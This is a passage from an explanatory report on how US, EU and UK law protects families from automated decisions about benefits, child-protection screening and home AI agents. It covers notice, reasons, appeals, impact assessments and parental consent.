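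The key points of ACF's March 2026 brief, which promotes predictive models for hotline screening, do not mention a requirement for human approval. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but it covers federal agencies, while states and counties run child protection. ACF could make human review a binding condition of its grants.

Some states have gone further. A 2025 Montana law requires a responsible person to review government bodies' AI decisions and recommendations that could affect someone's rights or privileges, though it does not guarantee that the review is any good. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That would cover a benefits chatbot but not a score that a family never sees. The better-known AI safety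 laws in California and New York mainly concern developers of the most powerful models, so they do little for a family in dispute with a county.

### Notice and a hearing before benefits end

The strongest American protection is much older than these systems. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City residents challenged how officials ended their welfare payments. The city gave them seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but offered a full hearing only after the money had stopped. On 23 March 1970, the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone who was still eligible might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing.

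The court required timely notice with detailed reasons. The person must be able to appear, present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer, although the state does not have to provide one. The official in charge must be impartial, decide only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result. An agency that stops welfare because of a computer's output has the same obligations, and telling the person only that the system flagged them would be a poor explanation.

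*Goldberg* does not cover every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a hearing, partly because eligibility did not depend on financial need. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. An agency that has not tested its software will find it harder to argue that a hearing is unnecessary, because testing should provide good evidence of how likely a mistake is.

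Under a 1988 US federal law on data matching, when a covered match suggests that someone should not be receiving a federal benefit, the agency generally cannot stop or reduce the payment until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, normally 30 days unless the programme has its own deadline. In the UK, HMRC adopted similar safeguards in March 2026.

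Families under investigation get less notice. To receive US federal child abuse funding, states must ensure that caseworkers tell parents what the allegations are at first contact, but this doesn't require caseworkers to mention a risk score. In the EU, the GDPR requires organisations to inform people about solely automated decisions. If an agency's staff actually make the decision, the agency may only have to tell families in general terms how it uses their data.

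### Reasons a family can use

A notice is of little use if the family cannot understand what it has to disprove. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. It ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an organisation could instead explain how different data would have changed the result.

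For the mother in the Avola example, a useful explanation would be that the system had counted her former partner's income, and that she would have qualified without it. She could then prove that he had moved out. If the explanation were only that the decision "took household circumstances into account", she wouldn't know what evidence to provide.

Article 86 of the AI Act will also entitle people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, including when an official made the final choice. The EU did not postpone this article, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which applies to benefits systems only from December 2027. Families probably cannot use it before then.

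Under the Constitution, American courts can require the government to give reasons for its decisions. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Seeing the formula allowed the recipients' lawyers to challenge the method itself, while an ordinary appeal might have corrected only one person's budget. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the method was arbitrary and violated the recipients' right to due process.

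### Challenging the result

A family can have the right to challenge a decision and still lose support while the challenge is under way. Britain's four safeguards let a family challenge an automated decision, but do not require the agency to wait for the outcome. Federal rules for Medicaid, which pays for home care in Arkansas, are stricter. The state must normally give at least ten days' notice of a cut and continue the care if the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect. Arkansas cut some people's care even though they had appealed promptly, so the protection also depends on the agency's staff and software following the rules.

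In American child protection, a parent can usually appeal a finding of abuse or neglect, and a judge has to approve a lasting removal, but a parent normally cannot appeal the decision to investigate. That is reasonable, because an agency could not protect a child in immediate danger if it had to hold a hearing first. However, a parent therefore cannot use an appeal to correct a faulty score before it leads to an investigation.

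### Assessment before anyone uses the system

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO considers automated decisions about children likely to create such a risk, so it always requires an assessment for them. If the organisation finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. But it does not have to publish the assessment, so parents may never see it.

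Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk systems to carry out a wider assessment. It must cover who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. This duty has also been postponed to December 2027. Since February 2024, state agencies in Connecticut have had to assess AI systems for discrimination before introducing them.

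An assessment is only as reliable as its evidence. The Dutch city assessed Avola without counting its errors, and the board that approved HMRC's scheme saw results from a different procedure, so a longer form would not have helped in either case.

### Parental consent covers data, not decisions

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires many commercial websites and apps to obtain a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of a recent update, which requires separate consent for many disclosures to other companies. The consent covers how a company collects, uses and shares the information, but the rule does not require the company to ask a parent before software acts on it.

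A mother might agree to let a family assistant store her eight-year-old son's voice recordings and school timetable. If the assistant later uses them to cancel his swimming lesson, the rule gives her no separate right to approve the cancellation. The rule also covers only information collected from the child, so it does not apply to his allergies if she types them in herself, although a mistake in them could do him much more harm than a leaked timetable.

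### A risk score that a screener follows

The mother of the hungry boy in Pittsburgh has few legal rights over the county's score. *Goldberg* does not help her because an investigation does not end a benefit, and ACF's wording is only guidance. The county's own policy requires a screener and supervisor to make the decision, but the county can change that policy. She has much stronger legal protection if the county tries to remove her children, because a judge must then examine the evidence.

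If a European city used the same model, whether Article 22 applied would depend on how staff responded to the score. If they rejected the defaults as often as Allegheny's staff did, the score would be far less decisive than in the SCHUFA case. But the score could still be decisive for a group of families, even if it was not on average. If screeners investigated 98 of every 100 families in the highest band and rarely looked beyond the score, those families would have a good argument that the software had made the decision. They would also have to show that an investigation affects them significantly, which should not be difficult when an official comes into the home and questions the children.

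Even then, a national law could authorise the system. The AI Act's duties probably would not apply, and the agency could withhold information if disclosing it would endanger a child. The family would have the general rights to see and correct its records, but might not know that a score existed.

### A benefit suspended by data matching

HMRC's first rollout took place under the old British rule. HMRC did not consider its decisions automated, because staff carried out the suspensions. But those staff had no payroll records to check, so a court could reasonably have concluded that their involvement was not meaningful. HMRC might then have argued that a law authorised the decisions.

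The new rule might not have helped the families any more. HMRC could have met all four safeguards after stopping the payments, by telling the families about the suspension, inviting their comments, offering a review by an official and allowing a challenge. The month's notice that claimants now receive is an important improvement, but it comes from HMRC's revised procedure, not the four safeguards.

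For a comparable American match, the 1988 law would have required verification and notice first. *Goldberg* might not have required a full hearing, because families do not have to be poor to receive Child Benefit. In the EU, the AI Act might not cover simple matching, even though it would cover a more sophisticated system that flagged the same families. The GDPR would apply to both.

### A family's own heating agent

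The law is weakest when the family uses the software. The GDPR does not apply to people who use personal data for purely household purposes, so a father who lets an agent track when his children are home does not need to assess the risks or provide an appeal. The company that supplies the agent still has duties for any data it handles. The household exemption would not cover a care company that installed the same agent in a grandmother's flat.

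The AI Act also does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The supplier could have high-risk duties if the agent were a safety component of certain regulated products. But in its July amendments, the European Union explained that systems meant only for automation or convenience do not have a safety function, and that the supplier determines the intended purpose. Google's statement that its home controls are "for convenience only" fits this description well. The definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers people's health, so a supplier could not rely entirely on describing its agent as a convenience. Most heating agents will still probably fall outside the high-risk category.

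Ordinary product law fills part of the gap. EU rules already require consumer products to be safe, and a new directive on liability for defective products will explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A family could use it to claim compensation if a faulty agent injured a child. But these rules don't require the agent to ask a parent before turning the heating down, or to keep a nursery above a particular temperature. In New York City, landlords must heat flats to at least 62°F (about 17°C) on winter nights, but that rule does not stop a tenant's own agent from turning the heating down to save money.
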